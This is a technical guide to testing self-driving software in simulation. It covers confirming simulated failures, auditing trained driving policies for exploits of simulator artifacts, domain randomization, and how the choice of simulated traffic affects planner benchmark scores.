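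Passes in the fast simulator were unreliable too. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed there during the search and reran them in the slow simulator, where 20% failed for the crossing pedestrian and 16% for FrenetiX. The paper doesn't give the sample size. The classifier had given each of these scenarios a probability above 0.8 that the two simulators would agree, so they should have been among the safest to leave to the fast simulator. A tester who uses such a method should rerun a random sample of the passes as well as the failures.

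### Whether agreement between simulators means that a failure is genuine

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco assume that a failure in all three of their simulators is a true defect of the driving system. That holds only if the simulators' errors are unrelated. As a made-up example, suppose a search finds 100 failures, of which 50 are genuine, and a second simulator reproduces 40 of the genuine ones. If the simulators' errors are unrelated, it might also reproduce 5 of the spurious failures by chance, and about 89% of the reproduced failures would be genuine. If instead 25 of the spurious failures come from an error that both simulators share, those 25 always reproduce. With 10% of the other 25 still reproducing by chance, about 59% of the reproduced failures would be genuine.

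| | Unrelated errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious failures that reproduce | 10% | 55% |
| Chance that a reproduced failure is genuine | 89% | 59% |
| Chance that a failure that doesn't reproduce is genuine | 18% | 31% |

Simulators share errors partly because they share software and modeling assumptions. Udacity and Donkey both run on the Unity game engine and treat vehicles as rigid bodies, and many fast simulators use the same kinematic bicycle model. But the most important shared error is often in the scenario itself. If a script makes a pedestrian walk into a stopped car, every simulator that runs the script faithfully will report a collision. Adding more simulators wouldn't expose that problem, so the constraints on other road users have to come first.

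Biagiola and colleagues tested the premise by comparing the combined result of BeamNG and Udacity with the result in a separate reference, Donkey, which simulates a specific electric model car at 1:16 scale. They used three lane-keeping networks, each in two versions: one trained on ordinary simulator images and one on images that another network had made to look real. In four of the six cases, the combined failure rates correlated better with those in Donkey than either simulator's own rates did. In one of these four, the correlation was 0.71 for the combination, 0.65 for BeamNG and 0.58 for Udacity. In one of the other two cases, the combination's correlation was 0.45, lower than that of both BeamNG (0.47) and Udacity (0.52).

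Agreement usually helped slightly, but it sometimes hurt. The reference was also a simulator. Some evidence suggests that the model car steers similarly in Donkey and on a physical track, but driving a small car on an empty road is very different from driving in city traffic.

Requiring two simulators to agree can also discard genuine failures. The fast simulator for Autoware supplies the exact positions of obstacles, while in CARLA, the slower simulator, the software has to detect them from simulated lidar data. If the software fails to detect a pedestrian, the crash will happen only in CARLA. A tester who kept only the failures that occurred in both simulators would have discarded about three quarters or more of the high-fidelity failures in the *SimFusion* data. Some of those may come from flaws in the simulated lidar, but the tester can't use the fast simulator to identify which, since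 it has no lidar.

The second simulator should therefore model whatever caused the failure more accurately than the first. Checking a missed pedestrian requires a different sensor model or real recordings of similar pedestrians, and checking a skid requires a better tire model.

### Testing on a track

A track test runs the real car, with its sensors and software, through a staged version of the scenario. It is slow and expensive, so the tester can try only a few cases.

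In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) made one of the earlier comparisons between simulation and track tests. They scanned part of a test facility in California and rebuilt it in a simulator. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian started, how far she walked before hesitating and how long she hesitated. They then picked representative safe and unsafe cases and staged them with a real automated car and a pedestrian dummy.

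On the track, 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe again, and in one run the car hit the dummy. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe there. These rates are better than the fast simulator's in *SimFusion*, but they come from a single scenario in a simulator built to match that track. Percentages like these can also come from very small samples. If 5 of 8 failures reproduce, for example, the rate is 62.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 91%.

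Fremont and colleagues chose parameters that their track equipment could reproduce, such as a pedestrian who walks in a straight line at a fixed speed. A tester who expects to use a track should do the same before the search starts, or the search may return a failure that the equipment can't stage. Each case also needs several runs, because people and machines on a track never repeat a movement exactly. The tester should measure what the dummy and the car actually did and rerun the simulation with those values. If the car passes both on the track and in the rerun, the track test didn't recreate the conditions of the original failure.

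### Asking people

Human reviewers can judge things no simulator has a rule for, such as whether a real pedestrian would behave like the simulated one. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* by Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) gives some idea of how far to trust reviewers. Its 50 participants watched simulated drives in BeamNG and CARLA, partly in virtual reality, and rated the drives' safety from 1 to 5.

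Participants rated drives in which the car left its lane as less safe than drives in which it stayed in, so their judgment broadly matched the automatic oracle. Obstacles also made a failing drive seem much less safe, and participants felt safer when they could control the car's speed with a keyboard. Virtual reality did not significantly change the ratings.

When participants explained how realistic they found the simulators, they commented most often on the look of the scenery and objects (46 comments, compared with 27 on the physics). Two topics drew more criticism than praise: the placement and number of objects in traffic, and whether road users followed traffic rules and common sense. People may therefore be better at spotting implausible traffic than wrong tire forces, and good graphics can make a simulator seem more realistic than it is. The participants came from a wide range of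 backgrounds, so engineers who investigate crashes might judge the physics better.

A reviewer should answer narrow questions, such as "Would a person start to cross here with the car this close?" and "Has the car behind had time to react?". At least two people should answer them separately, without knowing whether the run counted as a failure. Including some runs that passed can also reveal failures that the oracle missed. For example, Birchler and colleagues describe a car that ran a red light but passed because it stayed in its lane and the test checked only lane keeping.

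### Failures that remain in doubt

Some failures will remain uncertain after these checks. The tester should label a failure spurious only after identifying its cause and showing that the failure disappears when that cause is removed. If the only evidence against a failure is that it doesn't reproduce in a second simulator, it stays on the list as unconfirmed, with the results of every check. An unconfirmed high-speed collision should get a track test before a confirmed failure in which the car drifts slightly out of its lane.

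The reproduction rate should come from a random sample of the reported failures. If the tester sends only the most convincing crashes to the reference test, the rate will be too high for the rest, and so will any failure estimate that uses it. The record should also give the counts used to calculate the rate. For example, of 60 sampled failures, 36 might recur in all five reruns in the reference simulator, 9 in some of them and 15 in none. The reproduction rate is then 60% if a failure has to recur every time and 75% if once is enough.

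## Testing whether a trained driving policy exploits its simulator

A policy that exploits its simulator gets the same high scores as one that drives well, so policy training does not give the tester a list of crashes to check, as a failure search does. To tell the two policies apart, a tester needs to understand how policies come to depend on simulator artifacts, and then run tests in which those artifacts are missing or different.

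### How a policy learns to use an artifact

A policy in training chooses its actions partly at random. Occasionally a random action triggers an artifact, and the run earns more reward than usual. The training algorithm then makes the actions that led to the reward more likely, so the next batch of runs triggers the artifact more often.

This growth starts slowly and then speeds up. Suppose an exploit occurs in 1 run in 1,000 and each round of training multiplies its odds by 1.5. After 10 rounds it occurs in about 5% of runs, and after 20 rounds in 77%. A developer who watches ten runs after round 10 has a 57% chance of missing it.

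Longer training also gives rare artifacts more chances to occur. Jaeger and colleagues report that earlier driving studies used 1 to 10 million samples, while their largest CARLA run used 300 million. An artifact that random driving triggers on average once in 10 million samples has a 37% chance of never occurring in a run of that length, but would occur about 30 times in 300 million samples.

Some exploits earn more reward than normal driving only while the policy still drives badly, and waiting at green lights may be one of them. Suppose the car earns 1 point per step for holding the right speed, which is zero at a red light, with ten steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99. Lights are green for 3 seconds and red for 10. A car that waits through every green light earns a discounted total of about 64, and a car that drives on without ever crashing earns 100. But if a crash ends the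 run and the policy crashes after an average of 5 seconds early in training, driving earns only about 34. Waiting earns more until the policy averages about 18 seconds of driving before a crash.

Imitation learning can produce similar behavior without any reward. The policy learns from recordings to reproduce a demonstrator's actions, and it may rely on any cue that predicts those actions, even one unrelated to the demonstrator's reasons. This is called shortcut learning. A shortcut doesn't have to raise the score, so looking for suspiciously high rewards may miss it. The tester has to change the cue and see whether the policy's actions change too.

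Policies trained with reinforcement learning can also learn shortcuts. Jaeger and colleagues gave their policy a map with the planned route drawn on it. The reward allowed the policy to choose another lane, but it mostly steered by the drawn route and changed lanes wherever the route did, which led to crashes on highways. A version with a wider view and the route drawn only inside intersections had about a third fewer vehicle collisions. Removing a shortcut can still make a policy look worse on the benchmark. This version's Driving Score fell from 41 to 31 because it took more wrong turns.

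### A reward with fewer loopholes

Many driving rewards add up separate terms for speed, position and heading. Each term compares the car's actual value with a "desired" value calculated by hand-written rules. A policy can earn reward from some terms while giving it up on others, and it also earns reward for following the rules where they are wrong.

Jaeger and colleagues found that this problem can get worse with larger mini-batches (the sets of samples averaged for each network update). With the Roach reward, raising the mini-batch size from 256 to 1,024 samples lowered the Driving Score from 34 to 2. On many routes the car didn't drive but still earned the rewards for position and heading. With the CaRL reward, which is based on route completion, the same change raised the score from 21 to 38. They suggest that larger mini-batches remove random variation that would help a policy escape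 a mediocre strategy, but they did not test this.

The CaRL reward follows three principles. The total reward is capped. The reward specifies what the car should achieve but not how, so it contains no rule-based planner. The behavior that earns the most reward also earns the best benchmark score. Because of this third principle, any gap in the benchmark's scoring rules can carry over into the reward.

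The reward made larger training runs practical. Training on 300 million samples instead of 10 million, with a larger mini-batch, raised the Driving Score from 31 to 64 on longest6 v2, a set of 36 CARLA routes.

| Planner | How it works | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 |
| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 |
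| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning inside a learned simulator | 7 |

The Think2Drive score comes from Jaeger and colleagues' own reconstruction, since its code isn't public and some of its settings are unknown.

In nuPlan, CaRL scored 91.3 with replayed traffic and 90.6 with reactive traffic. This required a change to the reward. A nuPlan run always lasts 15 seconds, so a car that finished its route early had no further reason to avoid a collision, and the policies drove aggressively. Jaeger and colleagues therefore used

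new reward = 0.4 × (normal reward) + 0.4

at each of the 150 steps. The constant adds up to 60 of the 100 available points, which a car can collect just by staying out of trouble. Training in nuPlan also ignores collisions while the car is stationary, so parking could have become a new exploit. CaRL evidently didn't settle for it, since its progress score was 94 out of 100 with replayed traffic.

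A version of CaRL tuned to nuPlan's own scoring formula reached 93.9, slightly more than the 93.5 for a replay of the human drivers. This doesn't mean that CaRL drives better than people, because the replay passes through nuPlan's standard controller, which follows the human path imperfectly, whereas CaRL sets acceleration and steering directly. With perfect tracking, the human drives score 96.4.

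Jaeger and colleagues tested CaRL in the two simulators they had trained it in and left transfer to real cars for future work. Their results show that a simpler reward closes some loopholes, but they can't reveal an exploit that the benchmark also rewards.

### How PlanT 2.0 responds to altered scenes

PlanT 2.0 learned to drive by imitating about 500,000 recorded samples of PDM-Lite's driving. It scored 74.7 on longest6 v2, slightly more than PDM-Lite. Gerstenecker and colleagues then looked for shortcuts by moving one object, keeping everything else the same, and recording how the planned path and speed changed. They could do this because the planner's input is mostly a list of boxes for nearby objects.

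In one experiment, the car waited behind an obstacle while oncoming traffic blocked the other lane. Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated the car in small steps, as if it had begun to pull out. In all four scenarios, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed once the rotation reached about 10 to 15 degrees, although the oncoming traffic was still there. PDM-Lite pulls out only when the road is clear, so in the recordings a rotated car always meant the road was clear. The training data already included slightly shifted and rotated starting positions, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

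Gerstenecker and colleagues also moved the car toward the parked vehicle that cuts in. At longer distances, the planner slowed down as the gap shrank, before the parked vehicle had moved. Below 6 meters, it planned to drive into the vehicle's path at 36 km/h, a speed that covers 6 meters in 0.6 seconds. They point out that the arrangement of parked cars is unique to this CARLA scenario, so the planner can recognize the scenario in advance.

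Other changes gave similar results.

| Change to the scene | Sensible response | PlanT 2.0's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Move the roadworks to the opposite lane or beside the car's lane | Drive straight on | Swerve as if the roadworks were ahead |
| Remove the cones but leave the warning sign | Avoid the sign | Drive into the sign |
| Start closer to the roadworks | Change lanes more sharply or stop | Follow a path that hits the roadworks |
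| Raise the speed limit from 50 to 100 or 120 km/h while a pedestrian crosses | Stop in the same place | Stop closer to the pedestrian |

The planner had learned to recognize roadworks by the cones and had memorized PDM-Lite's nearly identical lane changes. PlanT 2.0 seems to use the speed limit as a substitute for the car's own speed, which it doesn't receive. Gerstenecker and colleagues had left the speed out because including it lowered performance in early experiments.

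In ordinary test drives, the planner also often accelerated after a collision and hit something else, because the recordings contained only successful drives. In CARLA, this can help the car push clear and complete more of its route. Imitation did not reward this behavior, but a policy trained directly on the Driving Score could learn it as a way to score higher. CaRL's training removes the incentive by ending the run at the first collision.

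A tester can use the same procedure on other policies:

1. Choose a moment when the right action is clear, such as waiting for an oncoming car.
2. Change one cue that shouldn't affect that action, in small steps across its whole range.
3. Plot the planned speed and path against the cue, and look for sudden jumps.
4. Restart the simulation on each side of a jump and let the policy drive.

The last step matters because a dangerous plan in an altered scene doesn't prove that the car would get into that position. The cue also has to be irrelevant. A car that is already halfway into the other lane may be right to finish the maneuver, so the tester needs some scenes in which stopping is clearly still the best choice. For a policy that uses cameras, the tester has to re-render each altered scene.

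### Exploits in simulated camera images

Some simulators generate their images with a neural network called a world model, which predicts the next observation from earlier ones and the car's motion. Training a policy inside a world model requires fewer interactions with the original environment. But it also makes the policy sensitive to the model's errors and bias, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026).

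In the classic example, *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a network to imitate part of the video game Doom, in which the player dodges fireballs, and then trained a policy inside the network. The policy found ways of moving that kept the monsters from ever firing, and it could make fireballs disappear as they formed. Neither trick worked in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually reaches situations unlike the network's training data, where the network's predictions are wrong. A later version of the work, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), reports that when the network has very little randomness, policies usually get a perfect score of 2,100 inside it but do worse than random play in the real game. The equivalent in driving would be a maneuver that makes the network stop drawing the oncoming car.

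A simulator can also modify real video. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes both approaches at comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance software. The company's reprojective simulator estimates the distance to every point in a recorded image and redraws the scene from a slightly different position. Distance errors, hidden areas and reflections distort the new image. The distortions grow with the shift, so the simulator usually stays within 4 meters of the recorded position.

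The distortions also indicate the correct action. If the simulator moves the car to the left of its lane, the correct action is to steer right, and the pattern of distortion shows how far the car has moved. Goff and colleagues report that their policy exploited this correlation to predict the correct action. These distortions are absent on a real road, so a policy that had learned to steer by them would lose its cue.

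Their remedy limits how much information about the image reaches the part of the policy that steers. A first network extracts features such as lane lines and the car ahead, and random noise during training limits its output to about 700 bits. Each noisy value can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + S) bits, where S is the signal-to-noise power ratio, so a value with S = 3 can carry at most 1 bit. The limit presumably leaves little room for distortions once the network has encoded the lanes and vehicles. Goff and colleagues don't compare policies with and without the limit, so the size of its effect is unknown.

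They also trained a policy inside a world model, which avoids reprojection but has its own errors. When they commanded a sideways shift of half a meter, the generated video showed a smaller one. They then tested their policies in MetaDrive, a simulator they had not used for training.

| Training method | Lane-centering tests passed | Lane-change tests passed | Error on recorded drives |
|---|---|---|---|
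| Imitation of recorded drives | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 | 0.361 |
| Reprojective simulator | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 | 0.369 |
| World model | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 | 0.394 |

MetaDrive renders its own scenes, so its images contain no reprojection distortions, and the second policy evidently could steer without them. The error on recorded drives would have been a poor predictor of the test results, since the policy that matched human drivers most closely failed most of the tests.

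Goff and colleagues also released both simulator-trained policies to a group of 500 users for about two months. Drivers had the system switched on for 48% of the distance with the reprojective policy and 52% with the world-model policy. This suggests that both policies were usable, but it is little evidence about crashes, because the driver had to supervise and a separate system controlled the speed.

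### Domain randomization

Domain randomization varies the simulator during training so that a policy can't rely on any single version of it. It can vary lighting, textures, camera position, friction, vehicle mass and steering delay. For example, a policy that steers by the exact shade of the simulated asphalt will do badly when the shade changes.

Too much randomization can destabilize training, according to *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025). Some methods therefore start with small variations and widen them as the policy improves.

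Randomization's main limit is that it can't remove an error that every version shares. Suppose a developer varies the wheelbase, mass and steering delay of a car that follows the kinematic bicycle model. The tires don't slip in any version, so every simulated car can take the 30-meter bend from the earlier example at 20 meters per second, which is too fast for a real car. Likewise, varying the weather doesn't affect a reward for standing still at red lights.

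An artifact can remain worth exploiting even if some versions lack it. If an exploit gains b points where it works and costs c points elsewhere, and it works in a share k of the versions, it pays on average whenever

k × b > (1 − k) × c

If the exploit gains 10 where it works and loses 5 where it fails, it produces a net gain on average when it works in more than a third of the versions. A policy that can distinguish the versions from its observations can do better by using the exploit only where it works.

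Theory supports randomization only under certain conditions. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that when the best policy for a set of simulators is used in reality, its average loss per step shrinks toward zero as the task gets longer. The proof requires the set to be finite or to vary smoothly. It also assumes that one of the simulators matches reality, which is false if they all share an error.

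*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that training on a limited number of random versions of the simulator also reintroduces the optimizer's curse, so the policy's score on those versions tends to overestimate its performance on others. A developer can correct part of the overestimate by scoring the finished policy on newly drawn versions, but these still contain the errors that all versions of the simulator share.

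Real drives can help choose the range over which to vary each simulator parameter. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) trains a policy in randomized simulations, measures its score on the real system, adjusts the ranges and repeats. This can correct a poorly chosen range of friction values, but it can't add an effect, such as tire slip, that none of the simulator's parameters represent.

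### Auditing a finished policy

An audit should start with the episodes that earned the most reward. The tester watches the top 20, plus 20 random episodes for comparison, and checks which terms of the reward function contributed most to each episode's total. A competent reference driver, such as a rule-based planner, should run the same routes. If the policy earns much more reward than the reference driver, the tester should find out how before concluding that it drives better.

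Watching earlier versions of the policy also helps, because an exploit can be obvious early in training and subtle later. After about 2 million samples, the Roach policy obviously waited at green lights, but a fully trained version only slowed from 4 to 3 meters per second near the light and then sped up to 5. The tester can detect this slowdown by plotting speed against distance to the light and comparing the plot with one from the same stretch of road without a light.

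The next step is to perturb irrelevant cues, as Gerstenecker and colleagues did. The map can be such a cue. PlanT 2.0's normalized Driving Score on the validation routes fell from 28.6 to 13.4 when they left the validation town out of the training data. That town had supplied almost 40% of the data, so part of the drop may come from the remaining data being less varied.

The tester should then vary friction, mass and steering delay over the range that real cars experience. A gradual decline in the score is normal, but if a slight loss of grip causes crashes on most bends, the policy was relying on the simulator's exact friction value. The simulator's time step should matter very little, because real driving has no time step. Halving it may expose an exploit like the one the soft robots used in the earlier example. Jaeger and colleagues trained CaRL at 10 steps per second and tested it at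 20, with the policy still acting 10 times per second.

Finally, the tester runs the policy in a simulator it has never trained in. A lower score there may only reflect unfamiliar images or a different vehicle, so the tester should also run the reference driver in both simulators. If the policy's score falls from 90 to 60 and the reference driver's falls from 80 to 75, the policy has lost 25 more points than the reference driver, and the tester should examine the episodes where it lost points. Da and colleagues point out that such comparisons need a metric that works identically in both environments.

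To confirm a suspected exploit, the tester removes the artifact from the training simulator and reruns the policy without further training. The drop in score estimates how much the policy depended on the artifact. The developer can then retrain the policy in the corrected simulator, but needs to audit it again because it may have learned another exploit.

The audit can also help choose among saved versions of a policy. Khor and Weng (2025) studied this choice for legged robots in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* and argue that the highest simulated reward is a poor guide. Their method gives extra weight, up to a fixed limit, to simulated states where a policy performed badly, and ranks the policies by the resulting worst-case average. They report that this predicts real performance more reliably than the ordinary simulated average. But the method can only reweight states that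 occurred in the simulator, so it won't reveal failures the simulator never produces.

### Results on real vehicles

Several recent projects have moved simulator-trained policies onto real vehicles. In *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues (2025) trained a path-following policy with a kinematic bicycle model and tested it in a real car on a 1.9-kilometer track at up to about 40 km/h. The policy drives a virtual car slightly ahead of the real one, and a separate controller makes the real car follow. The virtual car pauses for a step if the real car falls too far behind and takes two steps at once if the real car gets ahead.

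The real car's position differed from the virtual car's by an average of 2.9 centimeters sideways, with a maximum of 18.5, and by an average of 6.8 centimeters along the path, with a maximum of 50. These figures measure how closely the real car followed the virtual one, and the paper doesn't assess the policy's own driving. The same measurement could help detect a policy that relies on grip that real tires lack, because the gap between the two cars would widen in the bend. In *MILER*, a follow-up, Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026) add perception by converting camera and lidar data into the same kind of overhead map that the policy saw in training.

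The other results from 2026 are more limited. In *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility* (2026), a small vehicle with a camera had to pass a cardboard box 2 or 3 meters ahead to reach a goal at 4.5 meters. It avoided the box in every real trial, but its paths varied more from side to side than in simulation. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes policy training inside a world model and reports that the developer's road testers noticed improvements, but gives no measurements of them.

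Collision rates also need careful interpretation. During simulated training in *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), one policy's collision rate fell sharply, to between 0.31 and 0.48, when a less accurate overhead map replaced its exact one. The policy also drove much more cautiously and covered much shorter distances, so some of the improvement may reflect less driving. A road test should therefore report collisions per kilometer and include the situations in which a suspected exploit would matter. For example, a fast bend on a closed track can reveal that a policy relies on impossible grip, which a short corridor can't.

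## Choosing simulated traffic that does not flatter or mislead the planner

A planner can score well because the simulated vehicles around it are too accommodating, or badly because they drive into it. Apart from adversarial traffic, which is meant to cause crashes, a tester can choose among four kinds of traffic. The last is self-play, in which copies of one policy learn to drive among each other.

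| Traffic | Typical spurious failure | Typical missed failure |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed recording | A car hits an ego vehicle that is slower than the human driver was | A gap opens because someone once opened it for the human driver |
| IDM vehicles | Nobody makes room for a lane change | A car brakes instantly for an ego vehicle that forces its way in |
| Learned traffic | A simulated driver makes an error that people don't make | The model never produces a rare human reaction |
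| Self-play | Other cars follow a convention that the planner doesn't know | The planner and the traffic share a convention that people don't follow |

### Replayed recordings

Suppose a car followed the human driver at 10 meters per second with a gap of 15 meters, and the planner drives the same route at 9 meters per second. The ego vehicle falls another meter behind the human's recorded position each second, so the replayed car reaches the ego vehicle's rear bumper after 15 seconds, just as a nuPlan run ends. nuPlan penalizes a collision only if the ego vehicle is at fault, which keeps many of these spurious failures out of the score. But a planner that brakes hard for no reason, and would get hit from behind on a real road, may also lose few points.

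Replay can hide failures too, because the other recorded drivers were reacting to the human driver whom the planner replaces. If one of them slowed to let the human merge, the replayed car slows at the same moment for the ego vehicle, even if the planner approaches too fast. Replay also can't test a maneuver that depends on someone else's response. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who edges toward the next lane so that the car behind yields.

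### How an IDM vehicle brakes

nuPlan's IDM vehicles start at their recorded positions and speeds, then follow the center of their lane, as Karnchanachari and colleagues describe. The standard formula for their acceleration is

acceleration = a × (1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²)

s\* = s₀ + vT + v × Δv/(2√(ab))

Here v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and Δv the speed at which the gap is closing. The desired gap s\* consists of a minimum gap s₀, a time headway T and a term that grows when the vehicle is closing in. The constants a and b are the maximum acceleration and a comfortable deceleration.

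For example, suppose a car is cruising at its desired speed of 15 meters per second on an empty lane, with a = 1, b = 2, s₀ = 2 and T = 1.5, so its acceleration is zero. The ego vehicle then pulls out 12 meters ahead at 5 meters per second. The desired gap becomes 2 + 22.5 + 53, or 77.5 meters, and the formula gives an acceleration of −(77.5/12)², or about −42 meters per second squared. This is almost five times what tires can supply at a friction coefficient of 0.9.

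Even if the simulator limits braking to 8 meters per second squared, the IDM car starts braking immediately and matches the ego vehicle's speed with more than 5 meters to spare, so the planner passes the test. It should have failed, because a person who needs one second to react would use up 10 of the 12 meters before braking and hit the ego vehicle at a relative speed of about 8 meters per second.

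IDM vehicles also cause spurious failures. They respond only to the vehicle ahead in their own lane, so they ignore an ego vehicle waiting to change lanes, though many human drivers would let it in. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows a junction where an IDM car keeps to its lane center and cuts into the ego vehicle's path, while a car controlled by a more human-like model adjusts its turn to avoid the conflict.

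### IDM as both traffic and planner

nuPlan also offers IDM as a planner, which controls the ego vehicle with the same formula. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner from 2023, builds on it. It combines several sideways offsets from the lane center with several IDM settings, simulates each combination briefly and picks the one with the best score. Its success contradicted a common argument for learned planners, which was that rule-based planning generalizes poorly.

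PDM-Closed and the plain IDM planner use the same formula as IDM traffic, but this explains little of their success. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) reports their scores on Val14, a set of about 1,100 nuPlan scenarios. PDM-Closed scored 93 with both replayed and IDM traffic, while the plain IDM planner scored 76 with replayed traffic and 77 with IDM traffic.

Using the same formula for the planner and the simulated traffic can even lower the planner's score. When an IDM planner drives among IDM vehicles, neither the planner nor the traffic responds to a vehicle in the adjacent lane until it merges, which is sometimes too late. When Hagedorn and colleagues replaced the IDM vehicles with vehicles controlled by a learned model, the planner's score rose by up to 12% in some types of scenario.

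### Thirteen planners in learned traffic

The learned vehicles used SMART, a neural network that works somewhat like a language model. It divides roads and trajectories into short standard pieces and predicts each vehicle's next piece of motion. Hagedorn and colleagues trained it on 150,000 nuPlan scenarios. In simulation, it chose the most probable motion for every vehicle twice a second, based on the current scene, so the vehicles could respond to the ego vehicle from any direction. Choosing only the most probable motion makes the runs repeatable but leaves out unusual drivers.

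The tests covered 13 planners and a replay of the human drivers. On Val14, 12 of the planners scored between 2 and 8 points lower with SMART traffic than with IDM traffic, and the IDM planner's score didn't change. Scores fell most for time-to-collision, progress, comfort and at-fault collisions, which fits the explanation that IDM vehicles yield early and leave large gaps.

| Type of planner | Average change on Val14 | Average change on Test14-hard |
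|---|---|---|
| Imitation | −5.2 | −2.8 |
| Imitation combined with rules | −3.3 | −4.8 |
| Rules | −2.0 | −4.5 |

Test14-hard is a set of 280 scenarios in which PDM-Closed did badly. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that rules help in easy scenarios but can't express the negotiation that hard scenarios require. However, the averages for rule-based planners cover only two planners.

They also conclude that IDM traffic distorts the rankings, but the order changed very little with SMART traffic. On Val14, CaRL, PDM-Closed and a hybrid version of PDM tied at 93 with IDM traffic. With SMART traffic, CaRL scored 90 and the other two scored 89. Near the bottom, two imitation planners swapped places. On Test14-hard, CaRL led with either kind of traffic, and a few planners with adjacent ranks swapped places.

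Lane changes in dense traffic produced much larger differences. CaRL's score fell from 66 with IDM vehicles to 29 with SMART vehicles, and the scores of two imitation planners fell from 61 to 0. PDM-Closed's score fell only from 62 to 46, because rule-based planners tend to stay in their lane when they can't merge. CaRL had trained among IDM vehicles, which may have taught it to expect others to brake. In light and medium traffic, however, its score rose when SMART replaced IDM. Each traffic density had only ten scenarios, so one scenario can change an average by up to 10 points. Hagedorn and colleagues also note that many of the dense lane changes were nearly impossible.

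### A second learned model with the opposite result

nuPlan-R replaces IDM with a diffusion model, which starts from random trajectories and refines them step by step into plausible ones. Peng and colleagues give each surrounding vehicle an interaction score based on its distance, relative speed and heading. The model controls only the vehicles with the highest scores, and the rest replay their recordings.

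Both groups used Test14-hard, so their results are directly comparable. Each cell gives the score with IDM traffic, then the score with learned traffic.

| Planner | Hagedorn and colleagues (SMART) | Peng and colleagues (nuPlan-R) |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human driver | 69 → 64 | 69 → 86 |
| IDM | 62 → 55 | 62 → 57 |
| PDM-Closed | 76 → 74 | 75 → 67 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 76 → 72 | 76 → 67 |
| GC-PGP (imitation) | 43 → 41 | 43 → 46 |
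| PlanTF (imitation) | 59 → 58 | 60 → 73 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 68 → 63 | 69 → 76 |

The scores with IDM traffic agree almost exactly, so the differences come from the learned traffic models. Both models lower the scores of the rule-based planners, but imitation planners do slightly worse with SMART and mostly better in nuPlan-R. Diffusion Planner moves 8 points ahead of PDM-Closed in nuPlan-R but stays 11 points behind it with SMART, so the choice between these two planners depends on which traffic model is used.

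The pattern was similar on a random set of nuPlan scenarios. In nuPlan-R, PlanTF's score rose from 78.9 to 85.0 and the human replay's rose from 75.9 to 94.3, while PDM-Closed's fell from 91.6 to 90.6. RasterModel, a convolutional imitation planner, scored lower in nuPlan-R on both sets.

A likely reason is that nuPlan-R traffic stays close to the recording. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports Test14-hard scores of 69.7 for PlanTF and 76.0 for Diffusion Planner with fully replayed traffic. Diffusion Planner's score is almost identical to its nuPlan-R score of 75.7. On what appears to be the same random set, both planners' replay scores are within 1 point of their nuPlan-R scores. Planners that learned from recordings would naturally do well in traffic that resembles those recordings.

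The published realism tests don't show which model is better. Over 8 seconds of simulation, SMART vehicles were on average 0.75 meters from their recorded positions, compared with 9.6 meters for IDM vehicles. Peng and colleagues found that their traffic matches recorded times-to-collision more closely than IDM does, and that its collision rates are close to those in the recordings. But replayed traffic would match the recordings perfectly without reacting to anything, and a planner test depends on how other drivers react when the ego vehicle departs from what the recorded human did.

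A tester can check how a traffic model reacts to cut-ins by starting a simulation just before each recorded cut-in and comparing how hard the simulated and real following cars brake. This covers only cut-ins that people made, but it tests the model's reactions rather than its general resemblance to recorded driving.

### Self-play and its conventions

Self-play needs no recorded driving. As the policy improves, so does the traffic around it, and the situations get harder without anyone designing them. Gigaflow, a 2025 self-play system, trained on variants of a few synthetic CARLA maps. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) used real road maps and added scripted pedestrians, roadworks and crashed vehicles. The paper reports scores on Val14 with IDM traffic of 94.19 for TerraZero, 93.8 for Gigaflow and 92.13 for PDM-Closed. Raising about four of the 1,100 scenarios from a score of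 0 to 100 would produce a lead as large as TerraZero's over Gigaflow.

Agents that train together can settle on conventions that people don't follow. Suppose two cars meet head-on on a narrow road without markings. They pass safely if both steer to their own right or both steer to their own left. Early in training, chance might make the shared policy steer left 55% of the time. A car that steers left then avoids a collision in 55% of encounters, compared with 45% for one that steers right. Training therefore makes steering left more common, until every car does it. The policy then never collides with copies of itself, but it would collide with every driver who steers right.

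Lane directions on the map and penalties for driving the wrong way prevent this error. They don't determine who yields at a merge or how small a gap is acceptable, so the agents can still adopt their own conventions for both.

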